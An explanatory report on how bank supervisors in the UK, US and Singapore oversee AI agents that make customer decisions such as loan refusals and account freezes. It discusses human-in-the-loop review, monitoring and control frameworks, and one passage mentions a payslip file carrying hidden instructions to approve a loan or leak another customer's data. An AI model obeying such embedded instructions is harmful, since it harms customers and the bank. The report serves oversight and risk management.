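# Supervising banks whose customer decisions are made largely by AI agents

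## How AI agents make bank decisions, and who supervises them

Banks have used software to make routine decisions about customers for decades. The software can decline a loan application or stop a card payment without any member of staff seeing the case. Banks are now adding AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and take actions like these instead of only producing a score or text. AI-native banks go furthest, with AI systems making most decisions about customers by design and staff handling the exceptions.

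Customer decisions matter most to the public. These are decisions that change what a customer can do or pays, such as granting credit, freezing an account or rejecting a complaint. Bank supervisors differ on how to oversee these decisions when an AI agent makes them. Some would apply existing rules and judge a bank by how its customers fare. Others set out expectations specific to AI. A third approach, best developed in European law, gives customers legal rights against automated decisions. All three approaches have to deal with the same underlying process, which is much older than AI agents.

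### From application to appeal

When a person applies for a $5,000 loan, the bank first collects data from the application form, its own records and a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing histories. A model turns the data into a score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank also applies policy rules. For example, it may refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, or anyone whose repayments would take up too much of their income, whatever their score. The score and rules together determine whether the application is approved, refused or referred to an underwriter, the employee who judges loan applications.

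The bank then tells the applicant its decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice giving the specific main reasons. An applicant who disagrees can send missing documents, correct an error at the credit bureau, or complain to the bank and then to an outside body. If the customer was right, the bank should provide redress by putting them in the position they should have been in, with compensation where that applies.

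A card payment goes through the same chain in a second or two. The shop's terminal sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the card and the balance, and a fraud model scores the payment on factors such as the amount, the place, the merchant and the customer's recent spending. A rule converts the score into an approval, a refusal or a request that the customer confirm the payment. The notice may be one word on the terminal, and the customer may be able to appeal by replying to a text message. Some of the payments the bank stops will be false positives, which are legitimate payments that its system flags as fraudulent.

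The oldest scoring tool still in wide use is the scorecard, a table that awards points for each fact about the applicant. Statisticians usually derive the points from a logistic regression,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability of repayment, each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is the weight that past loans suggest for it. The lender then rescales the result into points. Suppose 600 points stands for odds of 30 to 1 that the customer repays, and every further 20 points doubles the odds. An applicant on 620 then has odds of 60 to 1, or a 1.6% chance of default, and an applicant on 580 has odds of 15 to 1, or about 6.3%. A lender that sets its cut-off at 600 has decided to accept no estimated risk above roughly 3.2%. Anyone with the table can add up the points and see which answers cost the applicant the loan.

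A machine-learning model, such as one that combines hundreds of small decision trees, learns from past cases how facts interact. It may predict better than a scorecard, but it is less explainable because it has no table to read. Explainability is the degree to which someone can find and state the actual reasons for a decision. The model's output is still a single number.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can read a payslip or an angry letter, neither of which fits into a scorecard, but it is less consistent than a scorecard. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that such models may answer similar questions differently, which is hard to justify where a bank has to treat customers alike. A language model becomes an agent when the bank gives it a goal, access to the bank's systems and permission to use them.

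### What an agent changes

Mills distinguishes automation from autonomy. Where software already assesses loan applications from start to finish, replacing it with a better model doesn't change the human role. An agent makes a difference in the parts of the process that people still handle.

At a conventional bank, the rules refer a self-employed applicant with an irregular income to an underwriter. An AI agent with the right permissions could handle the case instead. It could pull a year of transactions, request and read the applicant's tax return, and notice that a single client provides most of the income. It could then look up the lending policy, refuse the loan and write the letter. Nobody at the bank decided in advance which evidence the agent would gather or how many steps it would take, so two similar applicants may end up with quite different files. To explain the refusal, the bank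 has to reconstruct the agent's sequence of choices, whereas with a scorecard it could show how the applicant's points were added up.

In payments, an AI agent can affect more of a customer's finances than a fraud score, which concerns one purchase. An agent investigating fraud could go through the whole account, connect it to other accounts, message the customer, freeze everything and close the case. If the agent is wrong, the customer may lose access to their salary as well as the purchase.

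How much a supervisor should worry depends largely on the role people play in the process. Mills describes five roles. A person can be an *operator* who uses AI as a tool, a *collaborator* who works alongside it, a *consultant* who guides it while it leads, an *approver* who signs off what it has prepared, or an *observer* who monitors it while it acts within limits. With an approver, the AI might investigate suspicious activity and draft the report to the authorities, and an analyst would approve the filing. With an observer, the AI might handle customer-service requests from start to finish while staff review quality and complaints.

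Supervisors more often use two older terms. A *human in the loop* approves the output before it takes effect, as Mills's approver does. A *human on the loop* watches the system and can stop or reverse it, which is close to the observer. Neither guarantees much on its own, because reviewers with too many cases or too little information tend to let decisions through with little scrutiny. For this reason, IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, wants organisations to adapt how they use a human in the loop as agents become more capable.

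Banks already control their scoring tools through model risk management, the established practice of listing, testing, independently checking and monitoring the models they rely on. In the independent check, called validation, someone other than the builders establishes that a model does what it is meant to do, within known limits. The effort varies with materiality, or how much harm a given use could do, so a tool that drafts marketing copy needs less than one that closes accounts. Mills expects firms to extend this practice to agents, though the existing methods were developed for models that take fixed inputs and return a number.

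### Banks close to the AI-native type

Ryt Bank in Malaysia has the best-documented system. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), written by the system's developers, calls Ryt the world's first licensed AI-native bank. A customer types a request such as "pay people I owe", or uploads a photo of a bill. One agent, Guardrails, screens the message and can reject it as unsafe. Another classifies what the customer wants. For a transfer, a payment agent identifies the recipient, bank, account identifier, amount and purpose, and asks the customer for anything missing. The bank's back-end system then checks the balance and transaction limits and screens for money laundering. The bank sends no money until the customer presses *Approve*. For transfers between people, Malaysian rules also require a second proof of identity once the payment or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit.

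The human in the loop at Ryt Bank is the customer, and no employee approves the transfer. The agents work out what the customer meant, which is a much narrower question than whether to lend to that customer or keep the account open.

Ryt Bank's lending seems to run on different technology from its chat system. At launch, the bank advertised instant credit of up to 1,499 ringgit, with no documents required, subject to an eligibility check. TechNode Global reports that the bank chose a platform from the software firm Provenir to assess credit risk in real time and approve loans instantly. This suggests that credit decisions are automated, but not that an agent plans its own inquiries. The platform is also third-party AI, meaning AI that an outside supplier builds or runs. That is a little odd, because Chua and colleagues present building the chat system's language model in-house as a regulatory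 requirement, arguing that a bank must be able to verify and control the model's training data and updates.

WeBank, which opened in 2014 as China's first digital bank, has more than 440 million individual customers. In a press release about an industry award, WeBank (2026) describes a move to "AI-led execution", with people setting objectives and boundaries and providing oversight. AI has a more limited role in the examples than that phrase suggests. In certain credit assessments, it analyses a business's operations, finances and industry and writes a report to support the decision, which has cut approval times from days to hours. The bank also has more than 80 "digital employees", including one that collects information from several systems and assists with fraud investigations. The time per case has fallen from three days to five minutes.

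On paper, both of these assist staff, but a person who receives a finished file after five minutes has little independent basis for disagreeing with it, so the assistant's view may often become the decision in practice. WeBank does not state which loans or account blocks go through without staff. WeBank says its unsecured business loan, offered since 2017, had drawn more than 7 million applications by the end of 2025. That is an average of over 2,000 a day, and automated scoring presumably handles many of them. But WeBank was already using predictive models to assess risk before generative AI arrived, so the volume is not evidence that AI agents are involved.

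A smaller example is WeLab Bank in Hong Kong, which calls itself "AI-first". It says an "AI Loan Agent" at its subsidiary WeLend cut approval time by about 20%, which suggests that the agent took over only some of the steps.

None of these banks has publicly described an agent that refuses credit or freezes accounts on its own judgement. Banks are moving towards a fully AI-native model but have not reached it, and supervisors are preparing for it based on banks that are only partly AI-native.

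### How far other banks have gone

The best figures for established firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran jointly with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them for decision support. In the same group, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2% had broadly autonomous agents.

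The 2% represents two of the 105 firms, and neither is necessarily a bank, because insurers and investment firms also took part. Firms are also cautious in their plans. Counting both current use and plans for the coming year, 34% expect to use agents for automated customer communications, but no more than 9% expect to use them for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the participating firms.

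Other surveys report much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British regulators' survey. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Nearly half of the British respondents had an agent that acts within fixed rules, which counts as autonomous under a loose definition. Mills also complains that vendors stretch the word "agentic" to cover old rules-based workflows. Worldwide, 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents by April 2026, and the effect so far was more to improve efficiency than to create new kinds of business, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

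British retail banks have been among the more willing to try AI agents. In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported that three were preparing customer trials with the FCA. Starling planned a tool to set up standing orders and spending trackers at a customer's request. Lloyds was piloting a money-management assistant with employees and could imagine an agent that moves savings into tax-free accounts if the customer has agreed beforehand. These agents act on customers' behalf with the customers' own money and don't make decisions about the customers themselves.

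NatWest's project came closer to a customer decision. It was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, and their analysis will affect whether the bank upholds a complaint, even if an employee signs the letter to the customer. In the United States, Reuters found that JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work.

### Who supervises, and with what force

A prudential supervisor checks whether a bank is financially sound and can keep operating, while a conduct supervisor checks whether it treats its customers lawfully and fairly. The same fault can concern both. If an agent wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers, the conduct supervisor will be concerned about the unfair treatment. The prudential supervisor will be concerned that the bank has lost control of its lending, and will want to know what would happen if the agent lent to thousands of bad borrowers instead.

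| Jurisdiction | Prudential supervisor | Conduct supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks; Federal Reserve or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, together with the states, for state-chartered banks | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for banks with more than $10 billion in assets; mainly the prudential agencies for smaller ones |
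| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England | FCA |
| Euro area | European Central Bank for the largest banks; national authorities for the rest | National authorities |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | MAS |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | HKMA |

How supervisors divide their work affects who notices a problem. In Singapore and Hong Kong, a single authority sees both the bank's controls and its treatment of customers. In the euro area, the European Central Bank may examine how a large bank governs its credit models, while a customer's complaint about a refusal goes to a national body. Britain's two supervisors share the work on AI, and both have faced pressure to do more. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected a parliamentary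 committee's charge that the Bank, including the PRA, was taking a "wait and see" approach.

Supervisors also differ in how far they rely on binding rules rather than guidance. A bank that breaks a rule has broken the law, and the authority can penalize it for that alone. Guidance describes what supervisors look for and is not binding in the same way. The US banking agencies wrote this distinction into their regulations in 2021 and committed not to take enforcement action on the basis of guidance. The FCA's Handbook marks rules with an R and guidance with a G. MAS issues binding "notices" and non-binding "guidelines".

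Most of what supervisors have published on AI agents is non-binding guidance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, and its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from late November, sets out expectations. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines from Singapore's MAS cover every financial institution and every AI technology, and take effect on October 7, 2027, with room for institutions to phase them in. A bank that ignores them after that date will not commit an offence, but MAS can count this against the bank when it judges how risky the bank is and how closely to watch it.

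## The view that existing rules are enough

Under technology-neutral supervision, a bank must meet the same standard whether an employee, a scorecard or an AI agent makes the decision. Supervisors who favour this approach write few or no rules about AI. They apply banks' existing duties and ask whether the bank treated its customers well and controlled its risks. Britain's FCA and the US OCC take this position, although both published a good deal about AI in the autumn of 2026.

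### The case for judging results

A wrong refusal of a $5,000 loan does the applicant the same harm whether a human underwriter or an AI agent made the mistake. If stricter rules applied only to agents, a bank would have a reason to keep using underwriters even where agents made fewer mistakes, and customers would face more wrong decisions.

Rules for a specific technology also depend on how that technology is defined. Surveys disagree widely about how many financial firms have autonomous agents, probably because they define "agent" differently. If a legal duty applied only to software that counts as an "agent", every bank would have an interest in a definition that exempted it.

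Detailed rules go out of date too. The Bank of England and the FCA published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Rules drafted from it would probably have dealt with scoring models, and would have been a poor fit for an agent that chooses which documents to request. Respondents to the paper said that firms' existing governance structures were sufficient for AI risks, according to the summary in the Bank of England's *FS2/23*. This is weaker support than it looks, because many respondents would have had to follow any new rules.

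Supporters of this view also argue that existing rules keep responsibility with the bank. A bank given a detailed checklist for testing an agent can complete every item, still refuse the wrong people, and cite the checklist in its defence. A duty to produce good results removes that defence. It also leaves the design of controls to the bank, which knows its own systems better than a supervisor does.

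Judging banks by results assumes that somebody can see the results, which is hard in lending. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. An agent that turns away good applicants causes no visible losses, and the loan book may even look healthier. The bank can find such errors only by checking for them, for example by asking underwriters to decide a sample of refused cases again without seeing the agent's answer. Supervisors who take this approach therefore have to make sure that banks measure outcomes they have little commercial reason to measure.

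### The UK version: the Consumer Duty and worked examples

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is the main results-based rule in British retail finance. Unlike most of what supervisors have published on AI, it is binding. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding causing foreseeable harm, and supporting customers in pursuing their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price, whether customers understand what the firm tells them, and the support they get afterwards. Firms must monitor the results, and their boards must review them at least once a year.

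The Duty doesn't entitle anyone to a loan. British lenders must check that a borrower can afford to repay, so they can properly refuse someone who can't. A bank would have a problem if, for example, its agent kept misreading the payslips of people with two jobs and its own complaints records already showed the pattern, because the harm would then be foreseeable. Unequal results are another risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reads the FCA's approach as requiring firms not to use AI in ways that embed or amplify bias and leave some groups worse off, unless the firms can objectively justify the difference.

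Customers can't sue a bank for breaching the Duty itself. They can complain, but punishing a breach is up to the FCA, so the protection depends on the FCA's willingness to investigate and act.

The FCA has consistently avoided adding AI rules. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee in late 2025 that its approach remained technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's briefing. The Mills Review came out in early July 2026, after MPs had criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). The review proposed that firms respond to growing autonomy by extending the controls they already have. *No new rules as U.K. financial services sector champions AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that same week that the sector would not get a new rulebook.

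The FCA instead published a collection of examples showing good practice and areas for improvement on October 19, 2026, and updated it on December 1. It drew the examples from its supervisory work, discussions with industry and its AI Lab, including AI Live Testing, in which firms try out systems with the FCA's support. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the FCA concentrated on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services going when something breaks).

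One practice the FCA faulted was relying too heavily on suppliers, which O'Hanlon (2026) reported as the main warning in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. For example, a bank might rent a language model to read payslips, and an overnight update by the supplier might lead the bank's agent to start treating overtime as unreliable income. If nobody at the bank can trace the change to the update, or switch to another model, the supplier has in effect rewritten the bank's lending policy. The Consumer Duty already covers the resulting harm, and overreliance is an early sign of trouble that a bank can check for before any customer loses out.

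Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* (2026), thought the safeguards mattered most where AI informs decisions with large financial consequences for customers. Bradley also wanted firms to control each use of AI according to its own risks instead of applying one policy to every use.

On the day the examples came out, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed its plans in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to LawFuel's summary, the accompanying speech confirmed that the FCA was building the Mills Review's recommendations into its current work and was itself becoming an "agentic regulator". Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they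 meet the FCA's expectations. Firms that follow this advice will be treating the examples much like a checklist, which the neutral approach was supposed to avoid.

In November the FCA went further and set out expectations specifically for AI agents. It addressed them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, although its powers mostly cover the firms it authorises. The wider audience reflects how much of an agent's behaviour an outside supplier may determine. One expectation is that firms communicate transparently with customers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*. The Consumer Duty already required clear communication, so this expectation applies an existing rule to AI agents.

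### The US version: a guide for examiners

The OCC wrote *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, November 4, 2026) for its own examiners, who inspect national banks. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their potential and fast-growing capabilities. The term therefore includes AI systems that are no smarter than a bank's staff.

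The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework also doesn't make AI a separate category of risk. If an agent makes bad loans, the resulting losses are credit risk, and if it breaks lending law, that is compliance risk, just as with a human lender. Banks also don't need to state separately how much risk from AI they will accept (their "risk appetite").

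Handling AI within existing risk categories avoids a parallel bureaucracy, but a fault that affects several categories can look minor in each. A bad update to a loan agent might show up as a few odd refusals in compliance, a supplier incident in operations and a slight fall in lending. The OCC suggests that its framework can help trace such connections, but does not require banks to add up their AI risk across categories.

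The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the agencies' revised guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, covers the other kinds. It has sixteen components in six pillars, and the OCC intends to keep revising it. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may rank its uses of AI by those consequences, by transfer of agency (how much the system can do by itself) and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The comparison between the first and last rows below is the OCC's, and the middle rows apply the same criteria to lending.

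| Use of AI | If it fails | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Likely strength of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated model that drafts internal documents | Staff waste time | Very little | Staff read each draft | Light |
| Agent that recommends loan refusals | Good applicants may lose a loan | Partial | An underwriter approves each refusal | Moderate |
| Agent that refuses loans itself | Good applicants lose a loan | Full, for refusals | Staff monitor and can intervene | Strong |
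| Simple rules-based agent that starts transactions | Money may leave the bank for good | Full | Varies | Strong |

This ranking is sensible, and it should stay useful for longer than one based on the type of model. Its weak point is the oversight column. A bank could move its loan agent from the third row to the second by having an employee click *Approve* on each decision. If that employee had 400 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, they would have 72 seconds for each, and the decisions would stay much the same.

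### Six pillars and one loan agent

Suppose a national bank has an AI agent that handles applications for personal loans of up to $10,000. The agent can pull credit files and a year of account transactions, ask applicants for documents, reject applications and send the adverse action notices, all without an employee seeing the case. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the OCC's framework, gives enough detail to work out what an examiner might ask.

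The bank may document what the agent should and should not be used for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. For an agent that can refuse new loans, the document might rule out cutting the limit on an applicant's existing credit card, even if the agent finds something worrying in the transactions. The bank should review the agent's purpose and limits again after a material change, such as giving it access to another database.

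The OCC's risk factors include reversibility, effect on the customer, autonomy, sensitivity of the data and explainability, and the loan agent does poorly on most of them. The bank can formally reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. If the bank earns $400 on a good $5,000 loan and loses $3,500 on a bad one, a wrong approval costs it nearly nine times as much as a wrong refusal. A risk ranking based on the bank's own losses would therefore put an agent that only refuses people near the bottom. The agent ranks higher when the effect on customers is counted, as it is under the OCC's factors.

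**Control** is the broadest pillar. Staff could approve every refusal, or only those where the agent disagrees with the bank's scorecard, and monitor the rest. Monitoring counts as having a human on the loop only if the monitors have the authority and practical ability to intervene. Data controls cover what the agent produces as well as what it reads. If it wrongly summarises an applicant's income and the bank keeps the summary, the mistake could reappear in next year's application. The agent's permissions are also a security matter, because a payslip file could contain hidden instructions to approve the loan or reveal another customer's data. The law on refusals stays the same, even if how the agent reaches a decision makes the reasons harder to find.

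**Oversight.** Someone has to be responsible for the agent, and the board should hear about material problems, including how the bank compensated customers. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For example, suppose the agent approves 60% of applicants until an update makes it refuse every seasonal worker. If seasonal workers are 1% of applicants and the agent used to approve them at the average rate, overall approvals fall only to 59.4%. A dashboard of averages would not show the problem. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of this pillar, boards might set an AI risk appetite, although the same framework tells examiners not to require one.

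To be resilient, the bank needs to notice when the agent fails, suspend it and keep handling applications, perhaps with the old scorecard and a few underwriters. It also needs to find the people the agent wrongly refused and reopen their cases. The OCC includes outside agents that deal with the bank through its usual channels, so an examiner might ask what happens when customers' own AI assistants start submitting applications in bulk.

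For assurance, the bank needs evidence that its other controls work. This requires tests suited to the materiality of the use, records detailed enough to reconstruct a refusal, checks on the supplier, and an internal audit team willing to challenge the agent's owners. An examiner could ask for last month's disputed refusals and check how many the staff overturned, because a written policy that staff review them is not enough to show that the reviews work.

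A bank that could answer these questions would be running its loan agent reasonably well. If it can't, an examiner has to tie the weakness to an existing duty, because the framework sets no standard the bank could be faulted for departing from. That may have become harder. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reported in September that a joint rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had raised the threshold for formal criticism and left banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. An agent that wrongs a few thousand applicants may barely affect a large bank's finances, so the stronger case would probably come under consumer law, which at a large bank is mainly the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's job.

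### The objection that banks have to guess

Parliament's Treasury Committee argued in January 2026 that British authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. The guidance would also cover what is expected of executives under the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm. The committee did not ask for a separate AI rulebook, and its point was that existing rules can cover a firm's use of AI without making clear what the firm should do.

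Firms had much the same complaint. LawFuel reports that they liked the FCA's promise not to write AI rules but struggled to work out how the existing ones applied in new and untested situations. In *Look before you leap*, Kisby, compliance chief at the credit and risk software supplier Lenvi, gives real weight to the FCA's view that existing rules are enough if firms apply them rigorously. But Kisby considers the long-term effects on fairness, bias and accountability in credit decisions unsettled, and asked the Mills Review for clarifications.

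In evidence to the committee, TRAIS (2025) supported adapting existing rules but warned that regulators and developers might understand "explainability" differently. A developer might accept a ranking of the facts that most influenced a refusal, while a supervisor might want a reason that the applicant can check and act on. Both could sincerely call the agent explainable, and the bank would discover the disagreement only during an investigation.

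Industry doesn't agree on the remedy. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a trade body's submission to the Mills Review, asked for targeted clarity, especially where unregulated technology suppliers are involved. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification tied to clearly defined problems supported by evidence, presumably because examples tend to become requirements. Firms also already have a lot to read. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material relevant to AI in British finance within 18 months, each with a different mandate and different legal tools.

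Breeden rejected the charge on behalf of the Bank of England, while the FCA responded mostly with practical steps. It published its examples about ten weeks before the committee's deadline, then added the page on agents, and did not change the rules. The December 1 revision gives some support to the argument that rules would become outdated, since the FCA could update the examples after six weeks, while a rule change normally requires a consultation and a cost-benefit analysis.

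The reply meets part of the objection. A bank can learn from examples some of the practices the FCA likes or dislikes, but not how many wrong refusals are too many or what share of an agent's decisions staff should check. A bank designing an agent needs to know both. A defender of neutrality could fairly respond that no supervisor knows the right numbers yet, and that putting a wrong number in a rule would do more damage than leaving the number out. That argument is persuasive for now, but it will be less so once supervisors have seen a few hundred firms try, and they may be close to that point. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, and that lawyers expected supervisory and enforcement action. If the FCA can recognise failings at that many firms, it should be able to describe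 fairly precisely what it would have accepted.

US agencies have replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomed the end of a framework that fitted language models badly, but objected that nothing had taken its place for those models and that examiners would still ask questions. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) says that failing to comply with the new guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The November framework fills some of the gap, because banks can now read examiners' questions in advance.

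The OCC's guidance does not tell examiners which answers are good enough. It lists many things a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC can truthfully say that none of them is required. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents even though they are not binding. The old model-risk guidance had a similar status on paper, but American Banker recounts that the US Government Accountability Office still concluded it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. A cautious bank will probably build all sixteen components into its controls without any assurance that they are sufficient, while a bolder one may build few of them and be within its rights. Large banks can reduce the uncertainty by talking to their examiners through the year. A community bank that buys its loan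 agent from a supplier has fewer such conversations and may end up relying on the supplier's opinion of what examiners want.

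## The view that supervisors should spell out what they expect of AI

A bank that has to guess what its examiners want would be better off if the supervisor wrote it down. Singapore's MAS did this in October 2026, when it issued Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which set out how it expects financial institutions to oversee, list, rate, test and monitor their AI. A bank can learn much more about what to build from these guidelines than from a duty to produce good outcomes.

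### The case for writing expectations down early

Some controls have to be in place before an agent starts work. Suppose a bank launches a loan agent that saves its final decisions but not the documents it read or the searches it ran. A year later, a complaint suggests that the agent has been misreading tax returns. The bank can start keeping fuller records, but it can't recover the ones it never made, so it may never find out which of the past year's refusals were wrong. A supervisor that waits for bad results would step in too late to prevent this. If the supervisor had said in advance that an outsider must be able to reconstruct the agent's decisions, the engineers would have had a reason to keep the records, probably at little cost.

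Weak practice also gets harder to fix with time, as underwriters move to other jobs and other systems start to depend on the agent's output. MAS's main message, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*, is that institutions shouldn't wait until AI is entrenched before they control it. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, called for tighter controls on agents and warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A bank that reviews customer outcomes every quarter could let a fast-moving fault run for three months.

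Written expectations should also make examiners more consistent. If two banks rent the same loan agent, a credit specialist examining one bank might ask about defaults, while a technology specialist examining the other might ask which databases the agent can open. With a common text, both examiners would cover both subjects, and either bank could object to demands well outside the text.

All of this depends on the supervisor knowing what good practice looks like. MAS spent about eight years working towards its answer.

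### Singapore's path from principles to guidelines

Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* recounts that in 2018 MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. Under these principles, a firm should be able to justify AI-driven decisions that systematically disadvantage a group. Customers should be able to ask about such decisions, appeal against them and, on request, get an explanation of how their data affected the result.

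A bank could agree with all 14 principles and still not know which systems to test or how thoroughly. MAS and a group of firms tried to reduce this uncertainty through Veritas, a project that developed ways to measure fairness in uses such as credit scoring. In mid-2024, MAS reviewed how banks managed the risks of their AI models, and in December it published the good practices it had found. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, a law firm's summary, lists several of them. Before deployment, banks arranged independent validation or a review by colleagues, depending on the AI's materiality. After deployment, they controlled changes to the AI and monitored whether it behaved as intended.

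MAS based its expectations on what banks already did, which gave it some assurance that the expectations were achievable. But this also tied them to the AI of 2024, which was mostly scoring models and early generative tools. Practices that work at a large bank with its own validation team may work poorly at a small payments company.

MAS encouraged all financial institutions to use the 2024 paper as a reference. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all of them, and the consultation closed at the end of January 2026. Ho Hern Shin, the MAS deputy managing director for supervision, said clear expectations would help firms that want to use AI, according to the MAS statement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

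While MAS was considering the responses, its industry partners added practical detail. Project MindForge, which MAS launched to study generative AI, had produced a risk framework in 2023. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (Mondo Visione, 2026) reports that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners completed the project's second phase in March 2026 with an AI Risk Management Toolkit, which covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents.

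The toolkit's main document is a handbook with 17 "considerations", each broken down into practices that a firm can adapt. Its four parts follow the guidelines' structure, and it comes with case studies from the participating firms. A shorter handbook is meant for executives. Four days after the toolkit came out, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

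This arrangement lets MAS keep the guidelines fairly general while the industry updates the detail. The firms that MAS supervises helped write the description of good practice. They know what works, but they have little reason to recommend a control that none of them could implement.

### What the guidelines cover

The final guidelines keep the consultation draft's four areas: oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life cycle of each AI use, and the people and infrastructure a firm needs. *From principles to practice*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes what each area would involve under the draft.

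The board and senior management are responsible for ensuring that the bank can identify, assess and reduce the risks its AI creates. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that, in the final guidelines, this includes setting a clear risk appetite for AI. The board might, for example, let a loan agent refuse applications but not reduce anyone's existing credit. The OCC, by contrast, doesn't require US banks to have a separate risk appetite for AI.

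An **inventory** lists where the bank uses AI. The bank needs one because it can't control an agent its risk department doesn't know about. Agents make AI use harder to track because a team can assemble one from a language model the bank already rents and a few permissions to its systems. If the inventory listed only models, one entry might cover a dozen agents doing different jobs. Under the draft, a bank would therefore record uses of AI and make someone clearly responsible for keeping the list and assessing the entries.

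The bank then assesses the materiality of each use on three factors named in the draft. *Impact* is what a failure could do to the bank, its customers and others. *Complexity* depends on the technology, the data and how the bank applies them. *Reliance* depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how much people oversee it.

**Life cycle controls** apply from the first proposal until the bank switches the AI off, and materiality determines how strong many of them need to be. A bank should use data that is representative and fit for purpose, and decide how explainable each use has to be. The people overseeing an agent should have the skills and authority they need, and the bank should design the system so that they can oversee it. Records should let an independent reviewer understand how the AI was developed and potentially reproduce its results. Reproducing results is hard with a language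 model because its answers to the same prompt can vary.

The same expectations apply to third-party AI, and outsourcing doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they cover AI that outsiders develop, operate or provide, if the institution uses it to deliver a service. If a supplier won't tell the bank how it tested its loan agent on applicants with irregular incomes, the bank could run its own tests on old applications or send those applicants to an underwriter. If it did neither and the agent wrongly refused some of them, the bank could not blame the supplier's secrecy.

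### Two materiality assessments

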